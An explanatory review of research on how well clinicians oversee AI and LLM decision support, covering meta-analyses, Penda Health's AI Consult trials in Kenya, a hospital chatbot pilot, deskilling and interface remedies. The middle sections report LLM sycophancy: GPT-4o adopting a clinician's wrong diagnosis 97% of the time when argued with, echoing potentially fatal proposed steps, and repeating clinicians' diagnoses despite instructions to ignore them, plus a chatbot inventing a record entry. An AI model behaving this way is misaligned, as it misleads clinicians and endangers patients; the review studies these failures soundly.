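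For their scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) screened 5,850 articles and found 45 relevant studies. A scoping review maps the evidence without pooling it into one estimate. This one covers AI decision support in general, so it depends less on a few LLM trials. The tools improved decisions only some of the time, and it was often unclear why.

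Jackson and colleagues found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than inexperienced ones, though studies disagree. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with an LLM put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. But in Dratsch's study, beginners were also the easiest to mislead. If both patterns hold, the junior doctors who benefit most from a tool's correct advice are also the least able to supervise it when it makes mistakes.

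In their meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025 and could pool results from just two or three for each outcome. They estimated that clinicians with an LLM were 1.59 times as likely to be right as clinicians without one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is too wide to show whether LLMs improve or reduce accuracy.

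Wang and colleagues' estimate for combined diagnosis and management scores is a little more useful. Clinicians with an LLM scored 4.88 points higher, with an interval of 0.65 to 9.12. But the prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new, similar study would fall, ran from about −32 to +41 points. The average effect looks positive, but it doesn't help much to predict what would happen in a particular hospital with a particular model.

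Wang and colleagues also looked at documentation. Clinicians and LLMs together produced better notes, but the rate of factual errors was still about 26% to 36%. A second 2026 meta-analysis, by Chen and colleagues, covers diagnosis and triage. Bokov and colleagues summarise both meta-analyses as showing that clinicians with an LLM do better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic outcomes, but that the effects vary widely and publication bias is a substantial risk. If journals are more likely to publish trials in which AI helped, the average will be too high.

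All of these results compare clinicians who have AI with clinicians who do not. Judging oversight also requires a comparison with AI alone, because a supervisor who makes the output worse is not a safeguard. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments, most of them outside medicine. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than AI alone when the AI was better.

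HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* shares the abstract of an analysis of 52 clinical studies with a similar result. AI improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians using AI rarely outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone (full complementarity). A JAMA essay, reported on by Medical Economics, goes further and argues that physicians overseeing AI could make care worse wherever AI alone is consistently better than humans.

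Like the earlier calculation for the 2% tool, that conclusion assumes that all errors are equally serious, and none of these reviews measures whether clinicians catch the rare error that would badly hurt someone. The conclusion also assumes that the AI has all the relevant facts, which is usually true in the experiments because the written case includes them.

### When the AI has already heard the clinician's opinion

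Clinicians can also influence the AI when it is an LLM, because doctors often type in what they already suspect. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 variants of eight models.

The researchers first gave each model the case alone and asked for possible diagnoses and next steps. Then they gave it the same case with an expert's reasoning, which listed the correct diagnosis among others. In another version, the reasoning left out the correct diagnosis and proposed next steps that could harm the patient, as an inexperienced clinician might. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis each time.

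When given the expert's reasoning, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain was copying, because the answer was in the prompt. When given the misleading reasoning, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 variants. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the model in the Pakistani trial, but did not fall for the best variant of Gemini 3 Pro, a later Google model. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the proposed steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal.

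This is a problem for oversight because a second opinion is valuable only to the extent that it is independent. Imagine a doctor who gets 250 of 1,000 diagnoses wrong and an AI that gets 20% wrong, whether or not the doctor is right. If the AI works from the case alone, it will be right in 200 of the 250 cases the doctor got wrong. Now suppose the AI sees the doctor's diagnosis first. It is always right when the doctor is right, but when the doctor is wrong, its error rate rises by 30 points to 50%, which roughly matches the drop in GPT-4o's accuracy.

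| | AI sees only the case | AI sees the doctor's diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall accuracy | 80% | 87.5% |
| Doctor's errors where the AI is right | 200 | 125 |
| Cases that both get wrong | 50 | 125 |

In this example, seeing the doctor's opinion makes the AI more accurate but less useful as a check on the doctor. A hospital that measured only accuracy would conclude that sharing the opinion had improved the tool. With the average drop of 5.4 points instead of 30, the doctor and the AI would both be wrong in about 64 cases, so the harm depends heavily on the model. The example also overstates how well the AI working alone would catch doctors' errors, since real cases that are hard for doctors are often hard for LLMs too.

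When a doctor's suspicion has shaped an LLM's answer, the doctor will find this difficult to notice, because the answer reads like a separate opinion that agrees with theirs. Agreement would normally be a good reason for more confidence, but here the doctor may partly be reading their own opinion back.

Arguing with the model does not solve this problem. Lopez and colleagues also simulated a clinician who disagreed with the model's diagnosis. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's diagnosis every time the clinician was right, but it also switched 97% of the time when its own diagnosis was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Its agreement was therefore almost no evidence of who was right. The variants of GPT-5 that reason before answering were a better check on the clinician, giving up a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but they were harder to correct, accepting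 a valid correction only 26% to 28% of the time.

The clinicians in these arguments were simulated, and real doctors may phrase their suspicions less firmly. But there is evidence of the same effect in conversations with real clinicians. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, some clinicians gave the AI their own three diagnoses along with the case, and others gave it only the case. The AI was instructed to disregard the clinician's diagnoses so that its own list would be independent. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, its list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not.

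### What a written case leaves out

Wrong advice was often far more common in these experiments than it would be in a tool a hospital would buy. The advice contained planted errors in half of the cases for one group in Pakistan and in 30% of the later mammograms. The harm in practice depends on the damage per error and the real error rate. If wrong advice lowers the chance of a correct diagnosis by 29 percentage points, as it may have done in Pakistan, and a tool is wrong 5% of the time, the average loss is about 1.4 points, before counting any benefit from its correct advice.

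That estimate could be wrong in either direction. People who see many errors may become suspicious, so a more reliable tool could mislead users more often when it fails. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. A researcher can put a mistake into an easy case that the doctor would have solved alone, but an LLM's own mistakes probably cluster in difficult cases, where the doctor was less likely to be right anyway. In Everett's trial, where the mistakes were the model's own, clinicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's opinion.

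In the written cases, someone has also already taken the history, examined the patient and chosen which findings to include. Participants therefore cannot find out what the notes leave out, which is where a human check probably helps most. Everett and colleagues add that the format may favour LLMs, because their training text includes similar cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of LLM support have used static written cases or structured tasks. Its participants used the AI during a simulated consultation, which is closer to practice but still has no real patient.

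A careless answer in these experiments could not hurt anyone or lead to a lawsuit, and the US physicians received up to about $200 for an hour's work. Doctors may well check advice more carefully when a patient's life depends on it. But they may also check it less carefully on a night shift, when they lack the uninterrupted time that participants had set aside for the cases.

In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that researchers focus too much on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, and often miss when the AI is useful to clinicians. A doctor might reject a suggested diagnosis but order a useful test because of it, which most scoring systems would record as an override.

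Trials with real patients avoid some of these problems but have their own. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not. The researchers took this as evidence that the doctors had not copied the chatbot's assessments, but the notes would look the same if the doctors had barely read those assessments.

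## Whether oversight holds up in routine care

Participants in vignette studies had one case in front of them and time set aside to think. At Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staff see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years and then intern for one. Since 2024 they have been able to use an LLM to check their work, and two large studies have recorded how they respond to it.

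*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of AI Consult that Penda introduced in January 2025, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Whenever a clinician fills in part of the record, such as the history or the prescription, and moves on, the software sends GPT-4o everything written so far. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, and the clinician can choose whether to open it. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but they can still leave the plan unchanged.

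The LLM therefore comments on a plan that the clinician has already made, often while the patient waits.

### Why clinicians left alerts unresolved

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic between 30 January and 18 April 2025. For the other half, it ran in the background and logged alerts that nobody saw. Korom and colleagues could then compare how many visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert.

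In the first weeks, the alerts made almost no difference. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended in red in both groups, although Penda reviewed the alerts and thought most were good.

Distrust was only one possible reason. Penda staff watched clinicians at work and found that feedback arrived late because so many people were using the software at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda had a similar problem in testing, when it tried checking the record only as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable taking it back.

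Too many alerts were also a problem. In one early version, acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check of whatever the clinician was halfway through typing, which could set off another red alert, and so on. Missing details in the patient's history also triggered red alerts so often that Penda loosened the threshold. The details were reasonable to ask about, but asking about all of them would have changed how the clinics worked too much.

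Penda cut the tool's average response time to under three seconds and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit. It also sent each clinician their rate of unresolved alerts and their rank among colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end.

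During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after several red alerts from AI Consult went unresolved. The alerts recommended giving oxygen and checking the child's breathing again. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the software did not yet record acknowledgements and did not always display alerts.

Checking also takes time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 minutes in the other group. If the tool caused the whole difference, a clinician working back to back for eight hours would see 29 patients instead of 37. Visits grew longest where the software ran the most checks, which suggests clinicians spent at least some of the extra time on its feedback.

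The same trade-off affects tools meant mainly to save time, such as those that draft replies to patients' messages. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, cite one study in which such drafts did not measurably reduce workload, and another in which the drafts often needed substantial revision, especially when they delivered bad news. If reading and fixing a draft takes about as long as writing a reply, the clinicians who save time will mostly be those who check less.

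### Whether patients were better off

To measure the quality of care, Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the first month, visits in the AI group had 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

The paper also estimates that AI Consult prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Either care at these clinics had a lot of room for improvement or the raters were strict. Two physicians rating the same visit also agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error.

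A bigger concern is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the median note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. History-taking errors fell the most, by 32%, and raters are especially likely to see an error in history-taking when a clinician asks a question but doesn't write down the answer. Some of the improvement may therefore be better note-taking. OpenAI also funded the study, and its employees helped write it.

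Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to quality here, since patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%).

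A more rigorous test of patient outcomes began four days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial that randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The researchers randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who used the tool with some patients could not realistically forget what it had taught them when treating others. The main outcome was treatment failure, as judged by experts.

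Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The control group did slightly better in the raw numbers, but the AI group did better after adjustment. One likely reason is that the two groups had a different mix of clinics. The Pipeline clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI group, while Zimmerman had 401 in the control group and 1,088 in the AI group. If failures were more common at clinics with more AI patients, the raw comparison would hide a benefit of the AI.

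The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Five fewer would be well worth having when there were only about 20 per 1,000 to begin with, but the trial was too small to show whether that benefit is real. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation and death could take more than 100,000 patients.

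The trial may also have understated the effect. Penda had shown AI Consult to half of its clinicians until four days before the trial, so some of the control group had probably just spent weeks learning from it. Clinicians from both groups also worked side by side and could discuss cases.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the trial's visits again preferred the notes from the AI group. The odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high for that group. But prescribing antibiotics for fever, treating high blood pressure and diagnosing malnutrition did not clearly improve. These results suggest that the tool improved clinicians' notes and probably some of their decisions, but there is no proof yet that patients recovered more often.

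### What an override rate leaves out

In the same trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the LLM's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The override rate was 23% if only outright rejections count, and about 80% if any departure from the advice does. Most software that logs overrides has no way to record that a clinician followed the advice in part.

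Rejection rates from different tools are even harder to compare. In the Shanghai insulin trial, physicians rejected about 1% of the proposed doses. In the German breast screening programme, radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts that the software showed after they had found nothing. Much of the gap could be explained just by the fact that the Shanghai physicians were confirming a default, while the German radiologists had already reached their own conclusion, so the rates don't measure how carefully either group checked.

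The Kenyan panel also judged whether each clinician's decision to follow the advice or not was justified, and found 71.6% of the decisions unjustified. Even if it had objected to all 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, it would still have found 521 of the other 805 (65%) unjustified. These clinicians' main problem was under-reliance, the opposite of what many people fear from an LLM.

The panel may have been too harsh, because it worked from the record and clinicians sometimes know better. In Korom and colleagues' survey, one clinician complained that the tool gave red alerts for injections even after they had documented that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Overriding the alert was probably right in that case.

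AI advice can also be useful when clinicians reject it. In *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 studies in which researchers interviewed clinicians about AI tools or watched them use them. In several, clinicians who disagreed with the software responded by asking a colleague, ordering a test, examining the patient again, reading through the record or monitoring the patient more closely. One senior physician said a conflicting recommendation was a reason to go back and check whether they had missed something.

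An override log would count all of these as rejections. Parsons and colleagues couldn't estimate how often each one happens because the interviews in their review differed too much, and only eight of the 21 studies looked at tools in actual use. A hospital could estimate this better from its own records by checking what clinicians did in the hour after they dismissed an alert.

The review also helps explain why clinicians ignore some good alerts. In a study of a sepsis tool called Sepsis Watch, a nurse said that emergency doctors did not want to treat patients whose vital signs were stable, although the tool was meant to identify patients before they became unstable. An early warning is most useful when the doctor can't yet see the problem, but that is also when it looks most like a false alarm. In another study, a clinician mentioned a recorded temperature of 20, almost certainly a typing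 error. A few alerts caused by such errors could understandably lead clinicians to stop checking them.

### How often the advice was harmful

These clinicians were slow to accept good advice. In the terms used earlier, they had a low threshold for saying no, but this does not show that they could tell good advice from bad. In the trial, the panel rated 31 of the 1,000 outputs as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, 11 as plainly so, and 40 as neutral. Even if clinicians rejected all 82 of these, they must also have rejected 150 of the 918 good ones outright.

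Individual clinicians would also find it hard to learn what unsafe advice looks like. In Korom and colleagues' study, clinicians with the tool had a median of 395 visits in 11 weeks, and the first check came back red in roughly 40% of them. If about 4% of those alerts were unsafe, as in the trial, a typical clinician would have seen about seven unsafe alerts in that time, among about 150 others.

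An earlier review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found harmful advice more often. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had physicians examine 1,469 Penda records from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to click a button to get feedback. The LLM invented something in 3.4% of encounters, most often by expanding an acronym wrongly or getting a drug name wrong. Its advice was actively harmful in 7.8%. Clinicians did not change their notes in 62% of encounters, which would have protected some patients from bad advice and denied others good advice.

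Penda's own quality team had audited 100 random cases from the early months of the same version and found no unsafe output. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be well below one in 1,000, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The tool may have changed between the two reviews, or the reviewers may have had different standards. Either way, a hospital should be careful about declaring a tool safe based on one internal audit.

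The 2025 study by Korom and colleagues found no case in which AI Consult's advice actively caused harm, but this finding was based on only 12 staff reports. Staff had to notice a problem and take the time to report it. In three of the seven reports from the AI group, the tool had failed to suggest a safer alternative. One patient received a medicine that doctors should not give in the first three months of pregnancy.

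Omission errors like this were common. The physician raters found treatment errors in 34% of cases where the tool's last treatment check was green, and diagnostic errors in 21% of cases where its last diagnosis check was green. Penda had added the green tick because clinicians kept waiting to see whether an alert would appear. But a busy clinician could easily take the tick to mean that somebody has checked the plan and found it correct.

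### What happens when nobody sends feedback

Hospitals often rely on users to report bad outputs. Saint-Luc university hospital in Brussels tested how well this works using an LLM chatbot that it built into its patient records. The chatbot can search and summarise a patient's file, draft notes and suggest diagnoses, and clinicians can rate every answer.

In Griot and colleagues' one-month pilot of a hospital chatbot with 28 physicians, users rated 47 of the 815 answers they could have rated (5.8%). The hospital then gave the chatbot to all physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with it and left 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of the answers.

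The pilot physicians were volunteers who knew that people were watching how they used the tool, so a drop was to be expected. The drop also does not prove that clinicians stopped checking. A clinician who notices a wrong answer and disregards it without telling anyone has still overseen that answer properly, but the same error can mislead the next user.

Of the ratings submitted, 90 were positive and 100 were negative. Because people chose which answers to rate, this split doesn't show what share of all answers were bad. If 5% of the roughly 20,000 answers were seriously wrong, there would be 1,000 bad answers, and the 100 negative ratings could have flagged at most a tenth of them. If the hospital had instead paid someone to check 200 randomly chosen answers, it could have estimated that 5% rate to within about three percentage points.

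Griot and colleagues also doubt that people can supervise such a system continuously once it is part of daily work. They suggest random sampling, or a second model that checks for unsafe answers. Sampling still needs reviewers who know the patient. In the pilot, a physician reported that the chatbot had described palliative care as under consideration when this was not in the notes. The chatbot had made up the statement, which happened to be true, but only someone who knew the case could have confirmed it.

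Only 11% of conversations in routine use asked for decision support, and the hospital did not measure patient outcomes. The study shows that clinicians will use such a tool but does not show that they use it safely.

### Whether clinicians lose their skills

A clinician who relies on a tool for years might become worse at the job it helps with, and therefore worse at noticing its mistakes. Results from Penda suggest the opposite. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out.

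That could well be true, but the clinicians had the tool throughout. They may have become better at medicine or better at writing notes that GPT-4o rates highly. To find out which, Penda would have to turn the tool off and compare how the two groups treat patients.

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared detection rates in procedures done without AI before and after doctors had started using it in other procedures. Parsons and colleagues describe the results as early indications of deskilling.

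The study was observational, so it can't show whether AI caused the change. Doctors may have been busier in the later period. They may also have chosen to use AI for certain patients, in which case the patients examined without it may have differed from those in the earlier period. A comparison with detection over the same months at hospitals that never adopted AI would help. The strongest design would be a trial that randomly assigned some endoscopists to use AI for several months and then had everyone work without it.

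Even if the drop is real, doctors may have lost the ability to recognise a polyp, or they may have got used to the software pointing polyps out and searched less carefully when it was off. That habit might be much easier to fix than a lost skill.

Colonoscopy and Penda could also plausibly differ because of when the AI gives its input. Colonoscopy software marks the image while the doctor is still searching, so the doctor gets less practice at searching alone. AI Consult usually comments after the clinician has written something down. Parsons and colleagues recommend that clinicians form their own judgement before they see the AI's. Nobody has shown that this prevents deskilling, but it keeps clinicians practising.

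### What separated the better deployments

Penda used similar tools in the same clinics under different conditions, so comparing its deployments can help identify what makes a deployment work.

| Period | How the advice arrived | What clinicians did | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | When the clinician asked for it | Used it in about 60% of visits | No comparison group |
| February 2025 | Automatically, but often late | Left 35–40% of visits in red at the start | 4% fewer treatment errors, which could be chance |
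| March–April 2025 | Automatically and quickly, with coaching and personal feedback | Left about 20% of visits in red | 13% fewer treatment errors |
| April–July 2025 (trial) | Automatically, with no added incentives | Fully followed 19.5% of the red alerts reviewed | Better notes, no clear change in treatment failure |

The tool seems to have helped most when advice arrived while the clinician could still change the plan, and when managers followed up on what happened to the alerts. But Penda changed the software's speed, the coaching and the feedback around the same time, so we can't tell which mattered. The confidence intervals for February and for March to April also overlap, and the trial and the earlier study measured different outcomes.

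Advice that tells clinicians what they could do also helps. Parsons and colleagues found that clinicians were generally more positive about tools that recommended a specific step, such as a drug dose or a laboratory test, than about those that gave only a risk score. One hospital replaced the percentages in its delirium tool with three levels of risk shortly after launch, and staff found the levels easier to act on.

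Follow-up by managers carries its own risk, because Penda ranked clinicians by how few red alerts they left unresolved, and the easiest way to improve that number is to follow the software's advice even when it is wrong. If 4% of red alerts contain unsafe advice, a clinician with a perfect score may be supervising the software poorly. Penda could reduce this risk by having a senior clinician review a random sample of red alerts, including those where the clinician accepted the advice, and by giving credit for correct overrides.

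## What helps clinicians judge AI advice better

Clinicians who are suspicious of AI advice reject more of the good advice as well as more of the bad. A study of a way to help clinicians judge AI advice therefore has to report both how often they follow correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, but many studies report only an overall score.

Twenty hours of training did not stop planted errors from misleading the physicians in Pakistan. Most other remedies change the tool or the way clinicians work with it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides these remedies into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help people understand how reliable the AI is.

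### Explanations

In a study published in JAMA in December 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians can spot bad AI advice when the tool explains its reasons. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports the figures. The researchers gave 572 US clinicians nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and some came with an explanation based on the image.

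Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The standard model raised this to 75.9%, or 77.4% with explanations. The biased model lowered it to 61.7%, or 63.9% with explanations. The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and that gain could be due to chance. Two thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI could be systematically biased against certain groups of patients, so many may not have known what to look for.

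An LLM can give its explanation in sentences, which might work better. Spitzer and colleagues tested this in their experiment with 101 radiologists, where one group saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning along with its diagnosis. These radiologists were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation.

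Spitzer and colleagues' figures give limited support to their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed its advice 30.4% of the time if they saw the reasoning and 30.6% of the time if they saw the short output. The reasoning looks protective only in comparison with the ranked list of five diagnoses, which misled radiologists much more often.

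Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it did not. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so one extra correct case could explain up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. It had no significant advantage in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, though this analysis left out the cases where AI support made the most difference.

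Radiologists also followed a correct AI diagnosis about as often when its explanation was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%), which suggests they weren't checking the reasoning closely. The written reasoning may not match how the model reached its answer, and if it doesn't, checking it would reveal little about the answer.

In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations also made people a little more likely to follow correct AI advice but no better at telling it from incorrect advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) finds that in studies of clinicians, almost every type of explanation changed how much weight they gave the AI without necessarily improving their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. It also cites dermatology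 experiments in which LLM explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

The type of explanation matters. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a chest X-ray study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image itself than with comparisons to typical examples. The type of explanation also affected how much they relied on the AI, mostly without their noticing, so a hospital can't find out which explanations work by asking doctors which they prefer.

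### Citations and lists of options

A citation should be easier to check than an argument, because the doctor can read the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a system called CORA that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

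The sources were a useful clue. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most physicians thought at least one source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But the clue sometimes misled the physicians:

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
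| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row is worrying but covers only 48 decisions. Every physician saw citations, so the study can't show that adding them caused the deference. A physician who finds a wrong answer plausible may also be more likely to think the source supports it.

The table also shows under-reliance on CORA. In each of these 219 decisions, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. CORA was right in 171. The physicians ended up right in 141, so they would have done better by always switching to CORA's answer. Their judgement of the sources therefore did not make them better than CORA at settling these disagreements. Always switching would still be a poor rule on a ward, where a rare wrong answer might do great harm.

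Designers can also offer several options so that the clinician has to choose. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 US critical care physicians. Each physician decided on fluids and blood pressure drugs for four to six difficult sepsis cases, with AI advice on all but one. The advice was one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's advice.

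Physicians chose one of the best treatments in 47.1% of decisions without AI. The rate was 56.3% with a single recommendation, 47.9% with options to consider and 42.9% with options to avoid. A single recommendation was clearly better than options to avoid, but no format was significantly better than no AI.

The result for the single recommendation is still surprising, because always following it would have led to a best treatment only 31.8% of the time. The benefit came from adjusting the advice. When it was poor, physicians often chose a better treatment close to it, such as accepting the suggested fluids but changing the blood pressure drugs. They also chose the exact recommendation more often than unaided physicians did (26.8% compared with 8.0%), and they did this about as often when it was poor as when it was good.

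### Confidence signals

A confidence signal is meant to show clinicians how often a tool is wrong and which of its outputs to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested one in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of the cases.

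All the physicians saw the recommendations, and half also saw two cues that the researchers call a behavioural nudge. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, meant to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second was an accuracy rating for the case, with a traffic light. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the rating was the average confidence of three LLMs: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models' confidence was 100%.

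Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), a large effect for a change to the screen. In the same team's earlier trial, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points, so the nudge might recover about half of that loss, though the two trials used different models and physicians.

The abstract of *Mitigating Automation Bias* gives only this average across all six cases, with no separate results for correct and incorrect advice. If the nudge had no effect on the three cases with correct advice, it raised scores on the other three by about 15 points. If it instead made physicians doubt correct advice and lowered their scores by 5 points on those cases, it raised scores on the other three by about 20 points. The difference would matter in a clinic where 95% of the advice was correct, because a nudge with the second pattern of effects would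 do harm in most cases. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show whether the traffic light was necessary.

The planted errors may have made the models' stated confidence look like a better signal than it would be in practice. The researchers inserted mistakes into ChatGPT's advice and then asked three LLMs, including GPT-5.1 itself, how confident they were in the result. Doctors will face errors that a model made because it misunderstood the case, which it is less likely to detect than errors somebody else added.

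Accuracy on a standard test can mislead too. If ChatGPT is right 95% of the time on exam questions but 80% of the time with a hospital's own patients, showing doctors the exam figure could make them trust ChatGPT too much. The hospital would do better to display the accuracy it has measured with its own patients.

### Who gives an opinion first

A doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis first may anchor on it, giving it too much weight because it came first. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders using a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, 27 clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. In the other, 43 clinicians answered first, pasted their answers into the system with the case, and could then revise them. The system also produced a synthesis that showed where the two opinions agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis.

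Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

This seems to be only weak evidence against asking doctors to commit to an answer first, because GPT-4 alone scored 87%, so anything that moved clinicians towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. The result might reverse with a weaker tool or in cases where the tool was wrong, but the trial did not report results separately for right and wrong advice.

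The effect of the synthesis is harder to assess because both groups could see it, which left no comparison group without it. Everett and colleagues credit the customised design for the improvement, since physicians with ordinary ChatGPT had gained almost nothing on the same cases in the earlier trial by Goh's group. They may be right, but the later participants also had more experience with LLMs and were told to paste in the whole case, which physicians in the earlier trial did not always do. The 75% baseline also came from the AI-second group's own first answers, so some of that group's later improvement may have come from looking at the case twice.

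The AI often repeated the clinician's answers, so its second opinion was not independent either. An obvious fix is to run the model without showing it the clinician's answer, then reveal its output only after the clinician has recorded their own. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests, as an untested idea, recording both judgements before either is shared.

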